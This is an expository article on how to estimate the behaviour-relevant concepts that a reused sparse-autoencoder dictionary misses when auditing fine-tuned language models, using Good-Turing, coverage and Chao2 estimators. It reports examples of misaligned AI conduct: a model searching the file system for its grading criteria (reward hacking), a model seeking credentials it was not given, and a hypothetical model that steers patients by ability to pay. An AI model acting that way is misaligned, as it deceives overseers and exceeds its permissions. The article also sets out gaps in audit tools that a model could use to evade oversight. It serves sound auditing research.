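# Estimating how many behaviour-relevant concepts a fixed interpretability dictionary misses

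## Feature dictionaries, fine-tuning and three ways to miss a concept

Interpretability research tries to explain what a language model does from the numbers inside it. A common tool is the feature dictionary, a long list of internal patterns with short labels such as "Python code" or "apology". Making and labelling a dictionary takes a lot of work, so auditors, who look for hidden or dangerous behaviour in models, often before release, tend to reuse a dictionary made for an earlier model when they study a newer one. The newer model has usually had further training and may use concepts that the dictionary lacks. Estimating how many concepts are missing resembles an old problem in ecology, estimating how many species in a forest nobody has recorded.

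A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that activations carry rich information about the computation, but people cannot understand the raw numbers. Researchers first tried to interpret neurons, the model's individual units, one at a time, and often failed. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, recount the case of one neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

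The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. A concept is present on a token to the extent that the activation points in that concept's direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions can have only 4,096 directions that are perpendicular to each other, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

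A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned set that is much larger than the number of dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

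$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores the input for one pattern. The ReLU function sets negative scores to zero, so each entry $z_i$ is zero if the pattern is absent and otherwise a positive number showing how strongly it is present. The decoder multiplies each $z_i$ by its direction, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then adds up the results and a constant offset to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is one entry $i$, with its direction and its activation on each token. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise the loss. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. Gao and colleagues' own variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest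 entries of $z$.

The loss has no term for meaning, so a person or another language model labels the latents after training by reading the passages where each one fires most strongly and writing a description. Shu and colleagues give two well-known examples: a "sycophantic praise" latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which fires on phrases like "a generous and gracious man", and a "humans have flaws" latent in OpenAI's GPT-4.

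The standard measure of what a dictionary leaves out is unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction fails to reproduce:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over tokens. A value of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and one means it is no better than always guessing the average.

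Unexplained variance weights a concept by how often and how strongly it appears in the activations, so a value of 0.2 does not mean that the dictionary misses a fifth of the concepts. One frequent, strong concept can account for most of the unexplained variance, while a hundred rare ones together account for less than one per cent. Unexplained variance is also a poor guide to effects on the output. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one dictionary jointly on four chat models, then replaced each model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. For Alibaba's Qwen, the unexplained variance was 0.53 and the prediction loss rose by 0.05. For Meta's Llama, the unexplained variance was lower, at 0.32, but the loss rose by 0.15. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison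 is rough, but it shows that the two measures need not rise together.

Even a very large dictionary leaves out things that matter in the model it was built for. Gao and colleagues built one with 16 million latents for GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. It scored 98.2% on a common metric that compares using the reconstructions with setting the activations to zero. But when the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

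Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries are needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they stand. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards investigating present-day safety problems. If neurons turn out to be enough, auditors will have less need for a learned dictionary and less reason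 to worry about its gaps. However, Shone and Dunlap note that few interpretability tools currently work on neurons.

### Why auditors reuse a dictionary

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, which has already been trained to predict general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. In distillation, it is trained on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model may go through several rounds of fine-tuning, and each round can change the activations that a dictionary has to reconstruct.

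An auditor could train a new dictionary after every round. This is practical for a single modest dictionary. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports training an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about 4.4 hours on four Nvidia H100 chips. Covering every layer of a model family takes far more resources. For Gemma Scope 2, a suite of dictionaries and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters (*Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, Open Source For You).

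Labels are the more persistent problem, because a new dictionary has none. Wu and Che's main complaint about current auditing is that each new model requires training an SAE and then interpreting its latents from scratch. The test suite *AuditBench* (2026), which checks whether auditing tools can uncover hidden behaviours in language models, avoids this work by applying a ready-made Goodfire dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, with its existing labels, to the altered models.

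Reusing a dictionary also makes models comparable, because each numbered latent has the same direction whichever model the activations come from, whereas two separately trained dictionaries have no common numbering. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies the base model's SAE to its fine-tuned models for this reason. As a compromise between reusing a dictionary and training a new one, its makers can adapt it to the new model. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a pretrained Gemma 3 model comes with a version fine-tuned for the chat model. These versions help auditors of Google's own chat models but are less useful for auditing another company's private fine-tune of Gemma.

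The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes how Anthropic used this approach on a frontier model. The team trained an SAE on one snapshot from partway through post-training (the fine-tuning that follows general pretraining) and used it to analyse various early versions of the model. These versions were therefore more closely related to the model the dictionary was trained on than they would have been to a base model. The team listed worrying concepts, such as deception and reward hacking, and found latents that matched them. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where one of these latents fired unusually strongly. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model was searching the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work.

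The method produced useful findings, but it could flag a transcript only through a latent already in the dictionary. Anthropic supplemented it with tools that do not depend on a dictionary, including a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language.

### Three different misses

Suppose a chain of clinics fine-tunes an open base model to give medical advice. An auditor obtains a dictionary of 65,536 latents made for the base model, runs the fine-tuned model on 1,000 patient consultations, and records which latents fire in each one.

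(a) The first possibility is an unfired latent. The dictionary contains a good latent for dangerous combinations of food and medicine, and the model uses the concept, but nobody in these 1,000 consultations asked about grapefruit juice and statins, so the latent's count is zero. It might well fire in another thousand consultations.

How often this happens depends on how the auditor records latents as well as on how much text there is. *AuditBench* gives its auditing agent the latents from only 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest at each token, so a latent that fires weakly can also be missed. A latent with a count of zero may also be dead, meaning that it has stopped firing on any input, and so may not represent a concept that has yet to appear. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. They cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34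 million latents were alive, and they reduced the dead share to 7% in their own largest one. If 41,000 of the auditor's latents have fired, subtraction doesn't give the number of concepts still to appear, because the other 24,536 latents are an unknown mixture of rare concepts, concepts that never come up in medicine, and dead entries.

(b) A missing latent is more serious. Suppose the model has learned from the clinics' training data to distinguish patients who can probably pay for a private appointment from those who probably can't, and recommends follow-up visits accordingly. An auditor would want to know this, but the base-model dictionary has no latent for the distinction.

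In the decoder equation, the reconstruction can only add up columns that are already in $W_{\text{dec}}$. When the new concept is active, the encoder may switch on a few neighbouring latents (for money, say, or for booking appointments), and whatever they fail to capture stays in the error $x - \hat{x}$. Some combination of the 65,536 columns would almost certainly add up to the new direction, because the space has only a few thousand dimensions, but the encoder switches on only a few latents, and none of them has a label about who can pay. Sampling ten thousand consultations would not fix this, because sampling only adds counts to entries already in the dictionary.

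Even without fine-tuning, a dictionary can lack a latent for a concept the model uses because the dictionary is too small. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses 4,096 latents, while Gao and colleagues use 16 million. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could pick out known distinctions in 61 yes-or-no tasks, and larger dictionaries generally did better. So to find out what fine-tuning added, an auditor has to separate new concepts from those the dictionary already missed in the base model.

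(c) In the remaining case, fine-tuning changes what a latent represents. Suppose a latent in the base model fires on urgent announcements in news reports and is labelled "breaking news". After fine-tuning, it fires when a patient's symptoms suggest an emergency, and strengthening it makes the model tell the patient to call an ambulance. The auditor sees the latent fire, reads "breaking news" and moves on, so the tally is complete but the auditor has misinterpreted the latent.

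This is probably common. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning works largely by changing when and how strongly existing latents fire. A latent's effect on the output can change too. When Anthropic tried to explain how post-training had altered Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour, it found that the same latent often affected the output differently at different stages of training, so it could rarely attribute new behaviour simply to a latent firing more or less.

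A latent's label can mislead about its effect even when nothing has changed. Anthropic artificially strengthened a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" while an early version of the model was searching for credentials it had not been given. The model searched less, rather than more, and often refused to continue.

### The naturalist's field guide

The same three misses can happen to a naturalist who visits an island with a field guide to mainland birds. Each day she walks a different stretch and ticks off the birds she sees. Some species in the guide live on the island but she hasn't seen them yet, like the unfired latents. Other island species are not in the guide. If she only ticks printed entries, she will leave such a bird out or tick the nearest lookalike, however many weeks she stays. A species in the guide may also behave differently on the island, hunting lizards even though the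 guide lists it as a seed-eater.

Classical estimators of unseen species take a record like hers and use the species seen on only one or two days to estimate how many have not turned up yet. When many birds have been seen only once, the list is probably far from complete. It is probably close to complete by the time every bird on it has appeared many times. This method directly addresses birds that the naturalist would record if she met them, which correspond to an auditor's unfired latents.

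The auditor's main question is usually about the concepts the dictionary misses, and here the analogy with fieldwork fails because a fixed dictionary cannot add new entries. A competent ecologist who sees an unlisted bird records it as "unknown species 1", gives the next unfamiliar species a different number, and recognises each when it reappears. The estimators work on such records because they don't require names, only a separate entry for each species when it appears.

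If every latent that can fire on medical text has already fired in dozens of consultations, the estimators will put the number of unseen classes at or near zero. That will be right for latents, but the estimate would be the same whether the fine-tuned model used two concepts that have no latent or two hundred. To estimate how many such concepts there are, the auditor first needs a way to record one when it occurs, such as the second dictionary that Wu and Che train on what their first one fails to reconstruct.

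## Good-Turing and coverage: how much of the next document would be new

The standard estimate of what a sample has missed comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing, working on German ciphers, needed the frequencies of code elements so rare that many had not yet appeared in the intercepted messages. His colleague I. J. Good published the method after the war in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). Good considers $N$ animals drawn at random from a large population, each belonging to exactly one species. He estimates the chance that the next animal will belong to a species not yet in the sample as $n_1/N$, where $n_1$ is the number of singletons, the species seen exactly once. If a naturalist has netted 200 birds and 12 species are singletons, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 12/200, or 6%.

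Good later gave a short argument for the formula, which Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017) retell in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*. Suppose the naturalist nets one more bird, for a total of $N+1$. That bird's species is new exactly when the bird is a singleton, the only one of its species among the $N+1$. If the order of capture doesn't matter, the last bird is equally likely to be any of the $N+1$, so the chance that it is a singleton is the number of singletons among them divided by $N+1$.

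The algebra gives the same result. Let $p_i$ be the share of species $i$ in the population. The next bird belongs to species $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the first $N$ birds all miss that species with probability $(1-p_i)^N$. Averaged over possible samples,

$$\Pr(\text{next bird is new}) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_i (N+1)\,p_i(1-p_i)^N$$

The last sum is the expected number of singletons in a sample of $N+1$ birds. The naturalist has only $N$ birds, so she counts the singletons among them and divides by $N$. She doesn't need to know how many species exist or how common each one is. Good adds that the method works better when $n_1$ is larger.

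His wider result also corrects the frequencies of rare species. Good's estimate for the frequency of a species seen once in a sample of $N$ birds is $2n_2/(n_1N)$, where $n_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once (singletons) and $n_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. In a sample of 200 birds with 12 singletons and 3 species seen twice, the estimate is 1/400, half the observed frequency of 1/200. Singletons tend to be rarer than their observed frequency because the sample includes the rare species that were caught by chance and leaves out equally rare ones that weren't.

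### One document, many features

Good's model doesn't fit a language model's features, because a single document can show hundreds of them. In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) distinguish species problems, where each observation has exactly one type, such as the word at a given position in a text, from features problems, where an observation can have several, such as the words that occur anywhere in a document. Their main example is a police investigation of a mafia organisation near Milan. Finding unknown local branches is a species problem because each member belongs to one branch, while finding unknown members from records of meetings is a features problem because each meeting has several participants.

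Firings of a latent are too clustered for an auditor to treat each one as an animal in Good's model, which assumes independent draws. A latent for drug doses might fire on 400 tokens of one consultation and on none in the next fifty consultations, so those 400 firings are far from independent. Ecologists have a similar difficulty with flocks and herds. Chao and Colwell (2017) note in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* that counting the individuals in a flock or herd may be impractical, and that it is often better to record only whether each species was present in each net, plot or timed survey.

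The same kind of record suits an audit. Each document is a sampling unit, and each kind of thing the auditor counts is a class. For every document and class, the auditor writes 1 if the class occurs at least once and 0 if it doesn't.

The usual model for such a record is the Bernoulli product model. Each class $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of appearing in a document. This probability is the same for every document, and appearances are independent across classes and documents. Over $T$ documents, the number that contain class $i$, written $Y_i$, therefore follows a binomial distribution with $T$ trials and success probability $p_i$.

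In Good's model the $p_i$ add up to 1, because every animal belongs to some species and only one. Here they need not. If numbers appear in 80% of documents, apologies in 45% and Python code in 30%, those three probabilities already add up to 1.55. The total over all classes,

$$\mu = \sum_i p_i$$

is the mean number of classes in a document. It has to be finite, since otherwise a document could contain infinitely many classes, but it can be 3 or 3,000.

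### The missing mass

The chance that the next document is "new" is no longer a natural thing to ask about, since a document can bring several new classes or none. The useful quantity is the missing mass, the expected number of previously unseen classes in one further document. It is the sum of the probabilities of all classes that the first $T$ documents missed:

$$M = \sum_{i:\,Y_i=0} p_i$$

The auditor cannot compute this directly, because the unseen classes and their probabilities are unknown. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) estimates it in a few steps that closely follow Good's.

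Class $i$ contributes $p_i$ to the missing mass if all $T$ documents lack it, which happens with probability $(1-p_i)^T$. The average missing mass is therefore

$$E[M] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^T$$

Now consider the uniques, the classes present in exactly one document, and call their number $Q_1$. In a sample of $T+1$ documents, class $i$ is a unique if one document has it and the other $T$ lack it. There are $T+1$ choices for the document that has it, so

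$$E[Q_1 \text{ in } T+1 \text{ documents}] = \sum_i (T+1)\,p_i(1-p_i)^T = (T+1)\,E[M]$$

Dividing by $T+1$ gives the average missing mass exactly. The auditor has $T$ documents rather than $T+1$, and substituting the observed count gives the estimate

$$\hat{M} = \frac{Q_1}{T}$$

The substitution makes the estimate slightly too high on average. The excess is $\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{T-1}$, which is at most $\mu/T$ and usually far less.

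Ayed and colleagues also show that $Q_1/T$ is a leave-one-out average, the mean number of new classes that each document adds to the rest of the sample. To compute it, an auditor removes each document in turn, counts how many of its classes occur in none of the others, and averages the counts. Each unique is counted once, when its own document is removed, so the counts sum to $Q_1$ and their mean is $Q_1/T$.

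Suppose an auditor runs a fine-tuned model on 1,000 documents and records only the features that fire strongly, typically just a few per document. The figures are invented.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | $T$ | 1,000 |
| Classes present in at least one document | | 300 |
| Occurrences, counting a class once per document | $U$ | 3,000 |
| Uniques (classes in exactly one document) | $Q_1$ | 60 |
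| Duplicates (classes in exactly two documents) | $Q_2$ | 30 |

The estimated missing mass is 60/1,000, or 0.06 new classes per document. If the auditor kept reading, they would find a new class about once every 17 documents at first, and less often as the list grew. The estimate's upward bias is about 0.00006, small enough to ignore.

The missing mass here is the expected number of new classes in the next document. A value as low as 0.06 is close to the probability that the document contains anything new, but the missing mass can't be read as a probability when documents contain many new classes. Ayed and colleagues applied the estimator to human genomes, treating each person as a sampling unit and each genetic variant as a class. After 20 people from a Yoruba population, they estimated that the next person would have 88.3 previously unseen variants. After 40 people, the estimate had fallen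 to 26.6.

### Coverage, and why it can be high with many classes unseen

Whether 0.06 is a lot depends on how many classes a document usually has. Sample coverage makes the comparison. It is the share of all expected class occurrences that belongs to classes already seen:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i:\,Y_i>0} p_i}{\sum_i p_i} = 1 - \frac{M}{\mu}$$

The total number of occurrences divided by the number of documents, $U/T$, estimates $\mu$. For the 1,000 documents, $U/T$ is 3, so coverage is roughly $1 - 0.06/3$, or 98%.

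Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2013), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, give a slightly more exact estimator, which also uses the duplicates:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{Q_1}{U}\left[\frac{(T-1)Q_1}{(T-1)Q_1 + 2Q_2}\right]$$

The bracket corrects for the small upward bias in $Q_1/T$. Chao and Colwell derive it from the fact that the average missing mass equals the expected sum of $(1-p_i)$ over the uniques, divided by $T$. To use this, the auditor needs a typical $p_i$ for a unique, and a version of Good's correction for rare species supplies it:

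$$\hat{p}_{\text{unique}} = \frac{2Q_2}{(T-1)Q_1 + 2Q_2}$$

The bracket is one minus this fraction. In the example, $\hat{p}_{\text{unique}}$ is 60/60,000, or one document in a thousand, so the bracket is 0.999. Coverage is then $1 - 0.02 \times 0.999$, still about 98.0%. The correction matters more in small samples.

Chao and Colwell's data show how different coverage and missing mass can look. Observers in an Australian national park made twelve 30-minute bird counts at one site and recorded 27 species, with 102 occurrences, 9 uniques and 4 duplicates. The estimated coverage is high, at 91.8%, but $Q_1/T$ is 9/12, so the next count should add about 0.75 of a species to the list. The two figures are consistent because an average count included 8.5 species.

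Neither figure gives the number of classes still unseen. Coverage weights every class by its frequency, so missing a thousand classes that each appear in one document in a million barely reduces it. Two invented populations illustrate this for the 1,000 documents. In both, about half or somewhat more of the 300 observed classes are common enough to produce almost no uniques or duplicates, and the populations differ only in their rare classes.

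The first population has 163 rare classes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a document. A sample of 1,000 documents would, on average, miss 60 of them, find 60 once and find 30 twice. The second has 134 classes that each appear in three documents per thousand, plus 4,000 that each appear in one per hundred thousand. The same size sample would also contain about 60 uniques and 30 duplicates, and its missing mass would also be about 0.06, but it would miss nearly 4,000 classes. An auditor could not tell these populations apart from the table, and would report 98% coverage for either. The Chao estimators use $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ to set a minimum for the number of unseen classes, which is a safer use of such data.

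The auditor can still put an upper limit on how common any single unseen class is. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the probability of the most common class that the sample missed in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. Their bound for data with no known limit on the number of classes uses only $T$ and $U$. With 1,000 documents and 3,000 occurrences, it is about 0.009 at 95% confidence, so the auditor can be fairly sure that every class present in more than about 1% of documents is already on the list. If the missing mass is 0.06, at least seven unseen classes must share it.

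This is often more useful than coverage for an audit. The same team applied the bound to cancer genomes, where each extra patient was still adding new mutations at an almost constant rate. For four cancer types, they could still conclude that every unseen mutation affects fewer than 5% of patients. An auditor may be able to tolerate many missing classes if each is very rare, and the bound gives a maximum frequency for any of them.

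### How far off the estimate could be

Ayed and colleagues prove a limit on the error of $Q_1/T$. For any population with a mean of at most $\mu$ classes per document, the mean squared error satisfies

$$E\big[(\hat{M}-M)^2\big] \le \frac{\mu^2}{T^2} + \frac{2T+1}{T(T+1)}\,\mu$$

For large $T$ this is about $2\mu/T$, so the worst case grows in proportion to the average number of classes per document. They explain this with the example of a population with $\mu = 3$ made up of three unrelated populations, each averaging one class per document. Estimating its missing mass means estimating three separate quantities and adding them, along with their errors. They also show that no other estimator can improve on the worst case by more than a constant factor.

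Good's model has no such dependence. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), when each observation contains one species, the worst-case mean squared error is between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$ for sample size $n$, however many species there are. For 1,000 birds, the worst-case root-mean-square error is therefore about 0.025. For 1,000 documents with $\mu = 3$, the feature bound allows a root-mean-square error of up to about 0.0775, which is larger than the estimate of 0.06.

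That guarantee alone would make the estimate almost worthless, because it has to cover populations in which nearly every occurrence belongs to a very rare class. Such a population would have produced close to 3,000 uniques, but the auditor found 60, so the estimate is more reliable here than the guarantee implies.

The Bernoulli product model implies a much smaller error for data like these. $Q_1$ is a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes, one per class, so its variance is no larger than its mean. With a mean near 60, its standard deviation is at most about 7.7 uniques, so the standard deviation of $Q_1/T$ across repeated samples of 1,000 documents is at most about 0.008. The missing mass would vary too, since a different sample would miss different classes. The variance formula in Ayed and colleagues' proof accounts for both sources of variation and gives a typical error of about $\sqrt{Q_1+2Q_2}/T$,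 or 0.011, so a rough 95% range is 0.04 to 0.08.

That range relies on the model's assumptions, including that classes appear independently of one another, which they often don't. If the 60 uniques came one each from 60 documents, an error of 0.011 is reasonable. If all 60 came from one strange document, such as a consultation conducted in Latin, the next sample could easily have no such document or two of them, and the error would be nearer 0.06. The estimate itself doesn't change, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are independent. An auditor should therefore check how the uniques are spread over documents before quoting a margin of error.

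Ayed and colleagues also give a confidence interval that avoids large-sample approximations and holds for any class probabilities, though it still assumes independence. For the 1,000 documents, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.18. This is wide, but with $\mu$ near 3, even the upper end would put coverage at about 94%.

Small missing masses are harder to estimate in relative terms. The missing mass shrinks towards zero as a sample grows, so an estimator that always returned zero would eventually have a tiny absolute error despite being useless. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) therefore studies the ratio of the estimate to the true value. It proves that no estimator brings this ratio close to 1 for every population, even with unlimited data. $Q_1/T$ does so for populations with a long, regular tail of rare classes,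 which the paper describes as common in real applications. The estimate is more useful to an auditor with 60 uniques than to one with none, whose estimate of exactly zero isn't credible.

### Weighting new classes by their effect

So far, every new class counts equally, whether or not it affects the model's answers. An auditor interested in behaviour-relevant concepts, those with a measured causal effect on the output above some threshold, needs to weight the classes, and the derivation above extends easily to include weights.

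Give each class a fixed effect size $w_i$, such as the number of percentage points by which the class, when present, raises the probability that the model recommends a paid follow-up visit. The quantity of interest is the unseen effect per document:

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,Y_i=0} w_i\,p_i$$

Let $R_1$ be the sum of $w_i$ over the uniques. Each $w_i$ is a constant, so it passes through the earlier steps unchanged:

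$$E[M_w] = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)^T \approx \sum_i w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)^{T-1} = \frac{E[R_1]}{T}$$

The auditor therefore adds up the effects of the uniques and divides by $T$. This requires no effect sizes for unseen classes, because every unique is already in the record with a document to test it in.

Applying this to causal effects is an adaptation rather than a published result, but it has a close precedent. Chao and Colwell weight species by the lengths of branches on an evolutionary tree, so discovering a bird with no near relatives counts for more than discovering another finch species. For one extra sampling unit, their formula for newly discovered branch length reduces to nearly $R_1/T$, with branch lengths in place of effects.

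The simplest weight is 1 for a class whose effect exceeds the threshold and 0 for any other. If 10 of the 60 uniques exceed it, the auditor should expect 0.01 new behaviour-relevant classes per document, or about one in the next hundred documents.

Using the effect sizes themselves gives more information but a noisier estimate. Suppose 50 uniques shift the probability of a paid visit by 0.1 percentage points each, 8 shift it by 1 point each and 2 shift it by 20 points each. Then $R_1$ is 53 and the estimated unseen effect is 0.053 points per document. The two largest effects supply 40 of the 53. If the auditor redrew the documents and missed both, the estimate would fall to 0.013. The standard deviation of $R_1/T$ is about 0.03, more than half the estimate, compared with about an eighth for the plain count.

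Summing effects assumes that they are additive, but two features that each have little effect alone may have a large effect together. The average effect per document can also be tiny even when the harm is severe. A hidden trigger that appears in one document in a million and changes the answer completely, by 100 points, adds only 0.0001 points to the unseen effect. Neither version of the missing mass would give such a trigger much weight, so an auditor looking for one needs a targeted search.

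### What the estimates assume

The derivations assume that documents are independent. If the auditor's 1,000 documents were really 500 documents, each included twice by mistake, every observed class would appear in at least two of them. $Q_1$ would then be zero and the estimated coverage would be 100%, no matter how many classes remained unseen. Real samples are seldom this extreme, but several consultations with the same patient, or many prompts from one template, have a milder form of the same effect. They turn uniques into duplicates and so inflate the estimated coverage.

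The probabilities must also be the same in the sample as in the documents the auditor wants to know about. The sample can mix topics if the auditor draws at random from the whole mixture, since $p_i$ is then the average over topics. Taking the first 1,000 consultations of the year is riskier, because a winter sample may have few cases of heatstroke. An estimate from adult consultations is not reliable for a children's helpline, even if the same model answers both.

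Finally, the auditor has to identify classes correctly, and mistakes about rare ones matter most because the estimate depends mainly on $Q_1$. Colombi and colleagues point to genetic surveys in which copying errors create many species that don't exist, most of them seen only a few times. If 20 of the auditor's 60 uniques were such artefacts, the estimated missing mass should have been 0.04. Merging classes lowers the estimate instead, because recording two rare concepts under one entry turns two uniques into one duplicate.

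Model activations fit none of these assumptions well. If the auditor's classes are the latents of a fixed dictionary, the estimate of 0.06 new classes per document includes only latents that have not yet fired, not concepts the dictionary lacks.

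## Chao estimators: a minimum for the number of unseen classes

Coverage and missing mass do not determine how many classes a sample has missed. In the 1980s the statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate a minimum for that number, using only the number of classes seen once and the number seen twice. According to Chao and Colwell, she derived her formulas partly for their mathematical interest, and few people applied them until Colwell and another ecologist adopted them in 1994 and named them Chao1 and Chao2.

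Chao1 is for records that count individuals. If $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of species observed, $f_1$ the number seen as a single individual and $f_2$ the number seen as exactly two, the estimate of the total is

$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao1}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

*Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators* (Chao, Colwell and colleagues, 2009) applies the Chao1 estimator to 15,609 moths and butterflies from British light traps. The sample contained 240 species, of which 35 were seen once and 11 twice, so the estimated minimum is 296 species in total.

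Chao2 is for records of presence or absence in $T$ sampling units, and replaces $f_1$ and $f_2$ with the uniques and duplicates:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao2}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

In the same paper, a survey of 18 forest plots in New York State found 33 ant species, with 8 uniques and 5 duplicates, which gives an estimated minimum of 39 species.

An auditor needs Chao2, because a latent's firings tend to cluster in a few documents.

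### Deriving the minimum

Let $Q_0$ be the number of classes that appear in none of the $T$ documents. Under the Bernoulli product model, the average numbers of unseen classes, uniques and duplicates are

$$E[Q_0] = \sum_i (1-p_i)^T$$

$$E[Q_1] = \sum_i T\,p_i(1-p_i)^{T-1}$$

$$E[Q_2] = \sum_i \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,p_i^2(1-p_i)^{T-2}$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality relates the three. For any two lists of numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$,

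$$\Big(\sum_i a_i b_i\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i a_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i b_i^2\Big)$$

Take $a_i = (1-p_i)^{T/2}$ and $b_i = p_i(1-p_i)^{T/2-1}$. The left side is then $(E[Q_1]/T)^2$, the first sum on the right is $E[Q_0]$, and the second is $2E[Q_2]/(T(T-1))$. Rearranging gives

$$E[Q_0] \ge \frac{T-1}{T}\,\frac{E[Q_1]^2}{2E[Q_2]}$$

Chao2 substitutes the observed counts for the averages. The argument makes no assumption about how the $p_i$ vary from class to class.

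The two sides are equal only if every class has the same probability, which is rarely true. But common classes contribute almost nothing to any of the three sums. A class present in a tenth of all documents, for example, has practically no chance of appearing in two or fewer of 1,000 sampled documents. The bound can therefore be close to the true number when the rare classes have similar probabilities, even if the common ones differ widely.

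Chao and Colwell's second derivation, which starts from Good-Turing, makes this condition more precise. The missing mass is the number of unseen classes multiplied by their mean probability. Dividing the estimated missing mass, $Q_1/T$, by that mean probability would give the number of unseen classes, but the auditor doesn't know the mean. The uniques do have a known estimate, about $2Q_2/((T-1)Q_1)$, and unseen classes should on average be no more common than uniques. Dividing by the uniques' probability therefore gives a minimum:

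$$\hat{Q}_0 \ge \frac{Q_1/T}{2Q_2/\big((T-1)Q_1\big)} = \frac{T-1}{T}\,\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

The bound is nearly exact when unseen classes and uniques have about the same mean probability.

In both of the invented populations behind the 1,000-document table, the uniques have a mean probability of about one in a thousand, and the bound is about 60 unseen classes. In the first population, every rare class has that probability, so the true number is also about 60. In the second, the uniques are a mixture of about 20 classes that appear in three documents per thousand and about 40 that appear in one per hundred thousand. The unseen classes in this population number almost 4,000, nearly all of the rarer kind, and have a mean probability of about 1 in 67,000.

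### The bound in practice

With 60 uniques and 30 duplicates in 1,000 documents, Chao2 gives $0.999 \times 60^2/60$, or about 60 unseen classes. With the 300 observed classes, the total is at least 360. At least a sixth of the classes are therefore probably missing from the list, even though the estimated coverage was 98%.

The inequality holds for averages over many samples. In any one sample the estimate can exceed the true number by chance, and when the bound is nearly exact this happens about half the time. Chao and Colwell give a variance for the estimate:

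$$\widehat{\text{var}} = Q_2\left[\frac{1}{4}\Big(\frac{T-1}{T}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\Big)^4 + \Big(\frac{T-1}{T}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\Big)^3 + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{T-1}{T}\Big(\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\Big)^2\right]$$

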